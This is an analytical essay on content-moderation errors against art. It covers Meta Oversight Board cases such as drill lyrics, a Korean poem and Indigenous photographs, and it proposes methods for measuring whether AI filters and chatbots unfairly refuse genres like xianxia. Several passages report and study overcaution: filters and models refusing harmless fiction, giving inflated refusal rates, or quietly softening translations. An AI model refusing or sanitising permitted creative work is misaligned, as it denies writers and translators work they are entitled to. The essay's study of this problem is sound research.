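A similar mistake led to a ruling in April 2026. A Brazilian woman had posted nine images about older lesbians whose relationships people used to describe as close friendships. Two of the images contained "sapatão", a Brazilian slur for lesbians that she said she was reclaiming. Meta removed a different image, which contained no slur. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* decision doesn't say whether a person or a classifier chose the image. Meta's page, also titled *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026), calls the removal an error without explaining it.

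Meta overlooked the history of a word when it removed a Korean political poem. Lee Dong Soon's "The Scream of General Hong Beom-Do" imagines how a general who fought Japanese rule in the early twentieth century would react to a plan to move his bust from a military academy. After someone posted it on Facebook in September 2023, Meta removed it for cursing at Japanese people. The poem contains "wae-nom", which Koreans used for Japanese invaders during the occupation and which has since become an insult.

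Meta later accepted that the general was describing enemy soldiers. It had also removed the poet's own post, which prompted other users to share the poem more widely. The Oversight Board's *Political Korean poem* is a summary decision and doesn't explain how Meta found the post or who judged it. The case resembles fiction because the offensive word belongs to a character from a particular period, and a novelist writing about the same war would have trouble avoiding such words.

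### A drill track and a police request

In January 2022, an Instagram account that promotes British music posted a 21-second clip of "Secrets Not Safe" by the drill rapper Chinx (OS). London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta, warning that the track could provoke revenge attacks between gangs. Meta's specialists removed the clip as a veiled threat. Meta's rules for such removals required a reference to past violence and evidence from local context that the words could be threatening, and the police supplied the evidence from local context.

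In *UK drill music* (2022), Meta's Oversight Board agreed that the lyrics referred to a 2017 shooting but found no evidence of a credible threat five years later. Drill artists compete through violent boasts, so their lyrics are weak evidence of what anyone intends to do. The Board acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree, and outsiders cannot judge the police's evidence because the police request remains confidential.

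Meta also misunderstood the slang, taking "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, while the Board's experts read them as "gun" and "shot". The correct translation makes the lyrics more violent, so it would not have helped the artist. The reviewers needed to know how drill artists use such lines and to ask the police for stronger evidence.

An ordinary reviewer restored the clip after the user appealed, but Meta had allowed that appeal by mistake. Eight days later, after a second police request, the specialists removed it again. Meta also removed 52 other posts containing the track and added the clip to a bank of forbidden material, which led to 112 more automatic removals. Chinx (OS) lost his account because the removal of his own post put him over the strike limit. Meta then permanently deleted the account while the Board was still considering the case.

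The police first gave the Board incorrect figures, which still appear in the body of the ruling. According to the corrected figures, the police made 992 requests to social media and streaming companies between June 2021 and May 2022, and companies removed content in 879 cases (89%). Meta received 28 of the requests and removed content in 24 cases. All 992 requests concerned drill. In its ruling, the Board treats this as evidence that the police targeted one genre, but according to its later update, its question to the police was about drill. If so, the figures show how often companies complied, but not whether the police treated drill differently from other music.

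### An exception that users couldn't see

Some errors come from the published rule itself. In 2025, the Board ruled on four posts showing bare-chested Indigenous women, all of which broke Meta's ban on visible female nipples. Meta's internal guidelines allowed such pictures in some circumstances, but only specialist teams could apply the exception, and ordinary reviewers had no instructions to send suitable posts to those teams.

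Two of the posts showed Himba people in Namibia, where women may go bare-chested as part of their traditional dress. A nudity classifier removed a photograph of two women without human involvement, and a reviewer upheld the decision on appeal. Reviewers removed the other post, a video of a dance. A political party posted the third, a picture of Yanomami women in Brazil, and got it restored through a personal contact at Meta. The fourth appeared on a German newspaper's Facebook page, and Meta left it up. The restored post and the one left up both came from accounts that already had extra protection against mistakes.

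In *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women*, the Oversight Board restored the Himba posts, partly because the women appeared to know they were being filmed or photographed. It let the Yanomami picture stay but ordered Meta to remove the newspaper's picture. That picture apparently showed a Karo woman from Ethiopia, but it ran with an article about Maya parents in Mexico, who have no tradition of nudity. A majority thought this misrepresented her culture and harmed her dignity, while a minority considered it a small mistake by a third party.

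The Board asked Meta to publish the exception, but would still let only specialists apply it. A classifier could keep removing pictures like the Himba photograph unless ordinary reviewers learn to pass them on to those specialists. The Board suggested that reviewers could look for clues such as hashtags, body paint and ceremonial objects.

### Where the mistakes happened

The table has separate columns for how Meta found each work and what caused the mistake. Where Meta could not or did not explain its decision, the last column gives an interpretation.

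| Work | How Meta found it | Who judged it | Main cause of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wampum belt | Classifiers | Two reviewers | Human review: they overlooked the stated purpose |
| Soviet war poem | User report | Two reviewers | Human review: they took a quotation literally |
| Knin cartoon | User reports | Croatian-speaking reviewers | Human review: they read the rule too narrowly |
| Argentine poem | Classifier | Two reviewers | Missing context: they saw one image of eight |
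| Korean poem | Not stated | Not stated | Missing context: the history of a word |
| Drill track | Police request | Specialists | Outside pressure: weak evidence of a threat |
| Himba photograph | Classifier | Classifier, then a reviewer | Automation and a rule with a hidden exception |
| Brazilian carousel | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown: the image contained no slur |

Only the Himba photograph was clearly removed without a person deciding to do so first. For the wampum belt and the Argentine poem, classifiers selected the posts for human review, and two people then made the wrong decision. Adding a human reviewer is therefore a weak safeguard if that person has the same incomplete information or restrictive instructions as everyone else. Automation also spread one mistake by copying the drill music decision to 112 other posts.

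### What Meta changed

Meta restored the works the Board told it to where it still could, but was slower to make wider changes. The Board had recommended measuring reviewers' accuracy on art and human rights posts, and Meta first said it was assessing whether it could. By 2024, according to the Korean poem decision, Meta had carried out the recommendation. The decision doesn't include the results, so it is unclear whether reviewers from another region make more mistakes.

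After the drill ruling, Meta agreed to mention artistic expression in its public values and to explain the two kinds of evidence needed to classify a post as a veiled threat. In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding A Veiled Threat of Violence*, the company also promised to recheck a random sample of government requests and widen access to appeals. But it would not require the police to submit detailed evidence with each request, the recommendation that most directly addressed the cause of the mistake.

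Meta complied with the rulings on the four pictures of Indigenous women. Its *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), last updated that August, said only that Meta would explore adding details of the exception to its public rules. After the Argentine poem ruling, Meta replied that its existing procedures already covered testing new types of post, but the Oversight Board says Meta published nothing to demonstrate this. The Board also reports that 73 of its recommendations to Meta were still in progress by May 2026, some since 2023.

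A change Meta made for its own reasons may matter more to artists. In 2025, it said it was relying more on user reports and less on automatic detection for several kinds of violation, including hateful conduct. No user had reported the wampum belt or the Argentine poem, so both might have stayed up under this approach. The change would not have protected the war poem, which a user did report, and it will probably leave more hateful posts online.

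### What carries over to chatbots

Meta reversed its decisions on the belt, the war poem, the Korean poem and both carousels after the Board asked about them, so its staff could recognise the mistakes once they had a reason to look again. No comparable body hears appeals when Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini refuses a request. A translator whose chapter is blocked can complain on a forum, but nothing obliges the AI company to examine the passage or explain the decision.

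The Argentine case is the closest parallel to a program sending a chatbot one chapter of a web novel. The translator has one advantage over the poet, which is being able to add a plot summary to the request, but this helps only if the system uses the summary. A filter trained to react to certain scenes regardless of any explanation would be like a reviewer who sees all eight images but is not allowed to infer what the poet means.

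A model with knowledge of Croatian history should be more likely than one without it to flag a request for a comic story about a piper, some rats and a tractor in Knin. Training a model on drill slang but not on the genre's conventions might also make it refuse more lyrics.

AI companies could also repeat a mistake in Meta's record-keeping. When the Board asked how accurately Meta handled art that quotes hate speech, the company had no ready sample to check, because its reviewers recorded only whether a post broke the rules, not which exception allowed it. A company that records only whether its filter blocked a prompt would also struggle to find out how it treats danmei or drill.

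Of the concerns in these cases, the risk of a harmful work spreading applies least to chatbots. Meta sent the wampum belt to a reviewer because thousands of people might see it, whereas a chatbot's translation at first reaches only the person who asked for it. If that person publishes it, the platform can still review it. This weakens the case for refusing to translate a hateful speech in a novel, but not for refusing material that is dangerous even if only one person has it, such as working instructions for a poison.

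## How could one test whether a genre is flagged unfairly?

Outside researchers could test this without a company's records by sending passages to a filter or chatbot and recording the responses. They would collect passages from several genres, have readers decide which ones the content policy allows, and compare how often the system flags the allowed passages in each genre. A first study might compare xianxia with European-style fantasy.

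The researchers should pick novels at random and then pick a random passage from each. Searching for words such as "poison" would find difficult passages faster, but the resulting error rate would not apply to an ordinary chapter.

The labellers must know a genre's conventions well enough to say what a passage means within it. They also need to apply the fixed policy of the system under test, since Anthropic forbids some love scenes that OpenAI allows a model to translate. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement was 0.20 among people who used their own judgement, 0.15 among those given a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

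Companies' public rules are seldom that detailed, so the researchers would have to write their own guidelines, which a company could dispute. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers record which guideline they applied to each item. With that record, if a company objected to the researchers' reading of "glorify", the researchers could recalculate the results without the passages whose labels depend on it.

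### The disparity ratio and the sample size

For each genre, the false positive rate (FPR) is

FPR = harmless passages flagged ÷ all harmless passages

and the disparity ratio compares the two genres:

disparity ratio = FPR for xianxia ÷ FPR for European-style fantasy

If a filter flags 46 of 1,140 harmless xianxia passages and 23 of 1,140 harmless European ones, the rates are about 4% and 2%, and the ratio is 2. Researchers should report the rates along with the ratio, because in a 1,000-chapter novel a ratio of 2 could mean 40 wrongly blocked chapters instead of 20, or two instead of one.

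The number of harmless passages needed per genre depends on the two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, that the test should be able to tell apart:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). For 2% and 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does this kind of calculation.

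| Rates to tell apart | Harmless passages per genre |
|---|---|
| 2% and 8% | about 200 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% and 3% | about 3,820 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

If 5% of passages break the rules, the researchers need to collect 1,200 per genre to get 1,140 harmless ones. With three readers per passage and three minutes per reading, two genres would take about 360 hours, which a university group could manage. Studying a filter that wrongly blocks only one chapter in a thousand would take much more reading.

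Even 1,140 passages per genre would give only a rough estimate of the ratio. In the example above, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.3.

Taking several chapters from each novel would save effort, but chapters from the same novel share characters and plots, so each adds less information than a chapter from a different novel would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, on one reading test. Offsetting a threefold increase takes about nine times as many passages.

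Comparing many genres can also produce false positives. Ten genres make 45 pairs, and about two of those would look significantly different by chance at the 5% level. The *evalci* software can correct for this, and it counts every comparison, including any a researcher might prefer not to report.

### The same scene in two genres

A ratio of 2 would show that harmless xianxia gets flagged more often, but not that the genre's vocabulary is the cause. Matched pairs can test that. A writer who knows both genres writes each scene twice, keeping the plot, injuries, characters' ages and length the same. For example, a sect elder makes a disciple swallow a poison pill in one version, and a wizard makes an apprentice drink a poisoned potion in the other.

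A filter may react to such markers even when they are harmless. *Love Me, Love Me, Say (and Write!) that You Love Me* (2019), a paper on annotating song lyrics, describes a list of 32 words that a program selected as typical of explicit songs. About half were specific to rap, and the list included "homie" and "rapper". In the fantasy pairs, "pill" sounds more like a real drug than "potion" does. A third version with a wizard and a pill would show how much of any gap comes from that one word.

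*The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music* (Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich, 2016) reports a similar experiment on people. The researchers showed participants violent lyrics from a folk song, telling some that it was rap, telling others that it was country, and giving the rest no genre. On a nine-point scale, negative reactions averaged 4.72 for "rap", 4.10 for "country" and 4.06 with no label. The unlabelled average shows that the rap label made reactions worse, rather than the country label softening them. Whether participants thought the songwriter was Black or white made no detectable difference.

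Researchers could do the same with a chatbot by presenting one ambiguous passage as xianxia, as European fantasy or without a label. They should first check that readers can't guess the genre from the words alone, as Dunbar and colleagues did for the lyrics in another of their experiments.

Researchers analyse the pairs in which the system flags only one version. Out of 500 pairs, it might flag only the xianxia version in 30 and only the European version in 12. If the markers made no difference, those 42 cases would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

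Because refusals are partly random, the researchers should send each version several times. In one of Miller's examples, averaging four answers per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but even unlimited repetition cuts it by at most two thirds. After a few repetitions, it is better to write more scenes.

Matched pairs can't replace the random sample of real novels, because they are artificial and the scenes that are easiest to retell with wizards may be the least typical of xianxia.

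### Other explanations for a gap

One genre may contain more harmless passages that come close to breaking the rules than another. For example, a filter might wrongly flag 2% of mild passages and 8% of borderline ones, whatever the genre. If 20% of the harmless passages in one genre are borderline and 60% in another, the filter would wrongly flag 3.2% of harmless passages in the first and 5.6% in the second, a ratio of 1.75. To allow for this, readers can rate how explicit or violent each harmless passage is, and researchers can compare how often passages with the same rating are flagged in each genre.

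Readers' tolerance can also distort the results. Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (*If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, 2024) had three people decide whether passages of fan fiction needed a warning for violence. One flagged 9% of the passages, and the other two flagged 25% each.

If xianxia fans are more tolerant than other readers, the filter will look worse than it is. For example, if 5% of xianxia passages break the rules and fans label half of those harmless, a filter that catches 90% of violations and has a true false positive rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of about 4.3%, because many of its correct flags would count as mistakes. Having both groups label some of the same passages would reveal a difference in tolerance.

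Translation is harder to control. When Tasawong and colleagues prepared their Southeast Asian test, they found that translators working from scratch produced different texts, while those editing the same machine draft under strict guidelines produced nearly identical ones. But any error the translators miss in a shared draft will appear in every version. Chinese authors write both xianxia and European-style fantasy, so comparing the two in Chinese avoids the need for translation.

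Passages should also be about equally long, because a longer one has more chances to contain a trigger word. Researchers could then repeat the test with whole chapters to see whether context helps. The task and the wording of the request must also stay the same. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models wrongly refused 14.68% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, but 1.37% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another.

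Filters can change without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, resubmitted about 100,000 prompts to Perspective API, a toxicity filter that researchers often use. The number it rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in 2023. A team that tested xianxia in spring and European fantasy in autumn could mistake such an update for a difference between genres. Researchers should mix the genres in random order, record dates and resubmit a fixed set of passages regularly. Studies still can't be rerun once a company withdraws the filter they used, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

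The researchers can also check the test itself, much as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for changes in a model's behaviour. Comparing two random groups of xianxia passages should give a ratio near 1. A crude filter that blocks every mention of "pill" should give a high ratio for xianxia. To conclude that a filter treats the genres alike, the researchers should decide beforehand what ratio would be small enough, such as 1.25. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show this, because the sample may have been too small to detect one.

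### Counting blocks, warnings and softened scenes

A single refusal rate can combine prompts blocked by a filter with prompts refused by the model itself. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter blocked 17.4% of one set of difficult harmless prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals therefore came from the filter.

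Searching replies for stock phrases can overcount or undercount refusals. In the same paper, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when a judge assessed the whole replies, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, the method undercounted refusals (7.0% instead of 11.5%).

A test should record warnings and sanitised output separately from refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) counts only explicit refusals, not lectures or safer alternatives. That is a sensible definition of refusal, but it would count a softened translation as a success.

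To measure how much a model sanitises its translations, researchers could have readers list the details that a translation must keep, such as who kissed whom and what colour the curtains were. If the model drops 10% of the sexual details and 1% of the neutral ones, carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers could then compare that difference across genres.

AI judges could do some of this work cheaply, but people should check them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that, even in English, AI judges disagreed about whether replies contained enough warnings and, for prompts about violence, whether the replies were culturally sensitive.

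### Why a filter can't be equally fair by every measure

A company whose filter flags harmless xianxia more often than harmless stories in another genre might answer that its flags are equally reliable in both genres, and both claims can be true.

The same dispute arose over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The software's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with an equation:

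FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In fiction, *p* is the share of passages that break the rules, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of violations the filter misses. The equation follows from counting flags as shares of all passages. Correct flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) and wrong flags make up (1 − *p*) × FPR, and the ratio of wrong to correct flags must equal (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.

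A filter could miss 10% of violations in each of two genres, and be correct in half of its flags in each, yet flag harmless work in one genre about five times as often. This would happen if 1% of passages broke the rules in one genre and 5% did in the other, because the filter would then flag 0.9% of harmless passages in the first and 4.7% in the second. The company could equalise these false positive rates while keeping the miss rates equal, but then flags would be correct less often in the genre with fewer violations. As long as the genres have different shares of violations, no filter that catches some violations and wrongly flags some harmless passages can equalise the miss rate, the false positive rate and the share of flags that are correct.

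Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores under three fairness conditions. A score of 30%, for example, should mean a 30% chance that a case is harmful in each group. Harmless cases should get the same average score in both groups, and so should harmful cases. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same share of harmful cases. They can hold approximately only if one of those exceptions is approximately true.

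Some fairness criteria can be met together if others are relaxed. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that scores can keep the same meaning in each group while the yes-or-no decisions based on them have equal error rates. Chouldechova's equation still applies to those decisions, so the reliability of the flags would differ between groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that a system can instead catch the same share of violations in each group with equally reliable flags, if its false positive rates are allowed to differ.

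The false positive rate, the share of harmless works that a filter flags, is the right measure of whether harmless work suffers. Someone who writes a harmless danmei chapter is not responsible for how many other danmei writers break the rules. Researchers should also publish the share of flags that are correct, because moderators need reliable flags, and the share of rule-breaking works that the filter misses, because child-safety staff need to know what gets through.

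Matched pairs avoid much of this dispute. If readers confirm that both versions of every scene deserve the same label, both genres have the same share of violations, and the trade-off no longer forces their error rates to differ.

### What two existing datasets could supply

*WebNovelBench* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2025) uses 4,000 popular Chinese web novels from 2013 to 2020 to test how well AI writes stories. The novels include 1,281 of Eastern fantasy and 670 of Western fantasy, so researchers could compare the two genres in one language. If a filter wrongly flagged 4% of harmless Eastern fantasy passages and 2% of Western ones, a test with one passage per novel would have about a 74% chance of detecting the difference. The dataset uses ten consecutive chapters from each novel, so researchers could also test whether earlier chapters help a filter.

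The dataset has no policy labels, since Lin and colleagues scored only literary quality. It also has no translations and no novels by non-Chinese authors. "Eastern fantasy" is probably broader than xianxia, and novels popular on Chinese sites may contain little explicit sex because of restrictions there.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, with separate categories for xianxia and for fantasy and magic. The annotators who rated the texts for creative quality had to show some knowledge of different genres and complete eight hours of training. A test for unfair flagging could recruit genre-literate readers in a similar way. The benchmark's writing prompts could also help test whether chatbots refuse to write some genres.

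Its texts are less useful for testing filters. They have no policy labels either, and each category has only 20 to 40 pairs. With 80 texts per genre, a test could reliably distinguish a 2% false positive rate only from a rate of about 14% or higher. The texts also come from 20 AI models, so any scenes that those models refused or softened are missing.

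## How can policy designers judge a work in its context?

If a test shows that a filter flags harmless xianxia too often, the filter's makers can adjust its threshold. They can also change its rules, scoring scale, training examples or the background notes it can look up, or rely more on authors to label their own work. Researchers have built and tested systems of each kind, but none reported separate results for xianxia, danmei or manga.

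### Classifiers that read the rules

An ordinary safety classifier learns one content policy during training. A policy-adaptive classifier, such as the VModA image filter, reads the policy along with each item, so the rules can change without retraining. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two freely downloadable text models of this kind that work through a developer's written policy step by step before classifying an item. A web novel site could write a policy that allows characters to threaten to exterminate a clan but forbids working instructions for a real poison. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that step-by-step reasoning takes time and computing power. For its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which items get the slower check.

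*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image classifiers follow the rules they receive. It combines 265 pictures with different sets of rules to make 2,000 test items. For 262 of the pictures, the right answer is "allow" under some rules and "block" under others.

The table gives two scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. The rule-change score covers pairs of rules that require opposite answers about the same picture, and a system gets credit only if both answers are right. On that score, guessing at random would get about 25, and blocking everything would get 0.

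| System | F1 | Rule-change score | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 | 5.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 1.07 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.28 |

People scored an F1 of about 90. Llama Guard almost never got both answers right, so adding an exception for manga to its instructions probably wouldn't help much. The general-purpose models did better, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

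Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs in which the picture stays the same but the rule changes. One part of the training penalty is

penalty = max(0, *m* − (*s*₁ − *s*₂))

where *s*₁ is the model's score for "block" under the strict rule, *s*₂ is its score under the lenient rule, and *m* is the gap the trainers want. If *m* is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.7, the penalty is 0.7. The model can reduce it only by responding to the rule, because the picture is identical. Without this part of the training, F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

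The model was less reliable on rules it hadn't been trained on. Its F1 on those rules was 67.0, compared with 74.2 for Gemini, and on a new privacy rule it was right only 15.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% for Gemini. A site that writes its own rule for xianxia should test the classifier on that rule before relying on it.

One of the new rules, for gaming and creative platforms, allows gore in games, films and anime, and allows images of hate symbols or self-harm if they have "fictional framing". But the formula that produced the correct answers counts a picture as fictional only if it contains fictional graphic violence. A manga panel of a character about to jump from a ledge would be blocked because it shows no such violence. A real terrorist flag pasted onto a gory game screenshot would pass. A sensible moderator who read the written rule would probably allow the panel and block the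 screenshot.

PolicyShiftGuard got 76.9% of the decisions right on the new violence rules, including this one. A guardrail that hardly ever adjusted to new rules got 79.0%, so PolicyShiftGuard's score isn't good evidence that it applied the exception for fiction correctly.

The nudity rule for creative communities has a similar gap. It exempts art, but the researchers' definition of art lists oil painting, sculpture and "high-art photography". A classifier could follow that rule exactly and still block a manga nude that a site's owners meant to allow. Policy-adaptive classifiers make rules easier to change, but someone who knows the genre still has to write them.

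### Severity in place of yes or no

A yes-or-no classifier gives a character's mention of poison and a tested recipe for it the same label if both count as "unsafe". BingoGuard, Yin and colleagues' guardrail, also grades a chatbot's reply from 0 (safe) to 4, with a separate scale for each of 11 topics. For privacy invasion, for example, discussing the subject is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3, and instructions someone could act on immediately are level 4. A site for adult fiction could allow levels that a children's app would block.

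BingoGuard beat WildGuard, the best public guardrail in the comparison, by 4.3% at detecting harm. Ethics experts helped write the principles behind its severity scales, and people checked the first examples for each level. The researchers then trained a separate model to write replies at each level, and most severity labels in the training data only record which model wrote the reply.

The scales would need changes for fiction. Yin and colleagues consider seven features of a reply, including whether it gives instructions, how graphic it is and whether it warns against the harm or supports it. The last feature suits a chatbot's advice, but a novelist who describes a massacre without comment isn't endorsing it. A scale that rewarded warnings would favour narrators who lecture the reader. For fiction, designers should give much more weight to whether a work contains usable instructions than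 to the narrator's attitude.

### Classifiers trained on local examples

A company can also teach a classifier about a culture directly. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) trained guardrails on about 870,000 examples in each of eight languages used in Southeast Asia. Language models wrote the examples in the role of people of a given country, age and sex. To label each example, a model reasoned about it ten separate times, and the researchers combined the answers. This labeling was more than a hundred times slower than an ordinary check, so it is practical only for preparing data.

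On the Southeast Asian benchmark's hardest prompts, about things people in each country should not do, the largest SEA-Guard model scored 61.7 out of 100 in the local languages, compared with 40.3 for OpenAI's moderation service and 33.8 for Google's Model Armor. But ShieldGemma 27B, a larger general guardrail, scored 59.4, so using a larger model may achieve much of what local data does. Some of the SEA-Guard researchers also built the benchmark, and its scores don't show how many harmless stories a system would block.

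Adding general safety examples to SEA-Guard's training data made it worse on local subjects. A developer who mixes a small set of xianxia scenes into a large general dataset might likewise see little benefit.

Simulated viewpoints can also be stereotypes. Tasawong and colleagues had 32 native speakers check 100 examples each, and about 8% were both badly written and wrongly labelled. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese. Even accurate knowledge can produce a bad rule. The researchers note that a Buddhist bathing ritual takes place at the start of the Songkran festival in Myanmar but at the end in Thailand, and call the Burmese timing inappropriate in a Thai context. A classifier that learned to treat this as a safety issue might flag a harmless story about a Thai family that performs the ritual at the start of the festival.

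Local norms may also be harsher than the ones they replace. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes a filter for Arabic and English that scores each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 on safety and, separately, on agreement with norms widely held in Arab societies. An operator can set a threshold for each score. The largest version's cultural scores differed from the average human rating by 0.79 points, about as much as one rater typically differed from the others (0.80). On standard English safety tests, another version had an F1 of 0.84 (out of 1), close to the 0.86 of the best filter, which was more than three times its size.

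The cultural subjects include homosexuality, leaving Islam and the equality of men and women. The researchers produced examples of replies that don't fit by telling models to express values such as freedom of expression and gender equality. Four AI models served as judges, and the lowest of their ratings became the cultural score. A danmei romance, or a novel that sympathises with a woman who defies her guardian, would probably score badly. Many Arab readers may want such a filter, but gay Arab readers and religious minorities have obvious reasons not to. Fatehkia and colleagues chose not to model differences between Arab communities.

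With two scores, an operator can ignore the cultural one, but the separation is incomplete because the judges were also told to consider Arab culture and Islamic values when scoring safety. A company that wants local knowledge without enforcing every local taboo should use that knowledge to establish what a passage means, and use its content policy to decide what to allow.

### Notes written by the community

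Members of a community can also explain their own conventions. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 people from Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities on a tool that comments on online posts. (The Chakma are an Indigenous people who live mostly in the country's south-eastern hills.) The participants collected 132 examples of speech they found insensitive and explained why. When someone submits a post, the tool looks up the most similar passages in this collection and gives them to GPT-4 along with the post.

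In one post, a member of the Bengali majority told people who wanted the army out of the hills that they didn't know much. GPT-4 detected nothing hurtful in the post without the notes, but labeled it dismissive with them, a label that an expert on Indigenous rights considered more accurate. In another case, GPT-4 missed a vulgar insult to Indigenous women even with the notes.

The evidence is limited. The test posts came from the collection itself, so the program could look up explanations of the posts it was judging. Two experts each checked a sample of ten posts, and only 15 people took part in a study of how useful the comments were.

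Still, the method suits a genre with many conventions. Fans could write notes on what "courting death" means, or why unrelated disciples call each other brothers. An editor could correct a bad note immediately, without retraining anything, and a moderator could see which note influenced a decision.

The contributors would not represent everyone. Das and colleagues warn that even a system informed by a community can reduce a minority to one fixed identity. They recruited many Hindus from underprivileged castes, partly so that higher-caste interpretations would not dominate. Xianxia fans also disagree with one another, and some might write notes that excuse everything in their favourite novels. A note should therefore explain a convention, mention any dispute about it and leave the decision to the policy.

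### Labels chosen by authors

Authors usually know best what their stories contain. Archive of Our Own, a non-profit, fan-run fan fiction site, asks them to choose an age rating and to use four standard warnings where they apply: graphic violence, the death of a major character, rape, and sexual activity by characters under 18. Authors can also leave a work unrated or state that they have chosen not to use the warnings, so readers know it may still contain such material. They can add their own tags too, such as "blood drinking" or "slow burn". Volunteers try to standardise these tags.

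This system lets readers avoid a story without removing it for everyone else. For *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022) collected nearly 7.9 million works from the site, of which 571,525 (7%) carried the warning for graphic violence, and trained classifiers to predict that warning. They chose stories that should have been easy to tell apart, but the best F1 score was 0.798 (out of 1) when 40% of the stories had the warning and 0.686 when 20% did. In the second test, 38% of the best classifier's violence flags were wrong.

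A simple classifier that counted words throughout each story beat a more advanced one that could process only 512 tokens, less than a quarter of the typical story. For a web novel, too, a weaker model that processes the whole chapter may do better than a stronger one that processes only part of it.

Authors don't always choose sensible labels. Qiao and Pope (2022), in *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction*, read 20 works rated for general audiences and thought 15 of them unsuitable. The two researchers are not professional raters, and they objected to illness, death and dating as well as profanity, so another reader might have accepted many of the 15. Their classifiers predicted the full set of ratings poorly from short passages, with F1 scores below 0.4.

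AI companies can't simply copy this approach. The archive warns about characters under 18 because it hosts such stories, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid sexual content involving minors however an author labels it. The archive also carries no advertising, so it faces less pressure from advertisers. Labels work best for lawful material that some readers want and others want to avoid.

The table compares what a web novel site would have to do to add xianxia to each system.

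| Design | What the site would do | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-adaptive classifier | Write the genre's exceptions into the rules | Long reasoning is slow, and a badly worded exception misfires |
| Graded severity | Write a scale for fictional violence | Experts have to agree on the levels |
| Local training data | Produce and check thousands of scenes | Retraining, and errors copied from the model that wrote the scenes |
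| Community notes | Ask fans to explain conventions | A few contributors speak for many readers |
| Author labels | Ask authors to rate and tag their work | Some labels will be wrong or missing |

### One chapter, decided step by step

In an invented xianxia chapter, a sect elder slips a poison pill into a rival's wine. That night his disciples kill the rival's clan of 43 people, including servants and children, and only a ten-year-old boy escapes. If a translator sends this chapter to a chatbot, how should the chatbot decide whether to help?

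It helps to list what the chapter depicts before applying any rule. Song and colleagues prepared their test this way, using AI models to record facts about each picture, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and fixed rules to turn those facts into decisions. This chapter contains a murder by poison, a mass killing with some blood, and the deaths of children, but no sexual content. If two reviewers later disagree, the list will show whether they noticed different things or interpreted the policy differently.

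Reviewers can next consider whether a reader could use the chapter to hurt someone. Nobody can follow the elder's recipe for his pill, which calls for heating a thousand-year-old frost lotus and a serpent's gall over spirit fire for 49 days. Some xianxia authors borrow real substances from Daoist alchemy, such as cinnabar, an ore of mercury, but naming one helps a poisoner no more than mentioning arsenic in a detective novel does. The answer would change if the chapter gave a real toxin, a dose and a method of preparation. To check, a reviewer can set aside the characters and the magic and see whether a working procedure remains.

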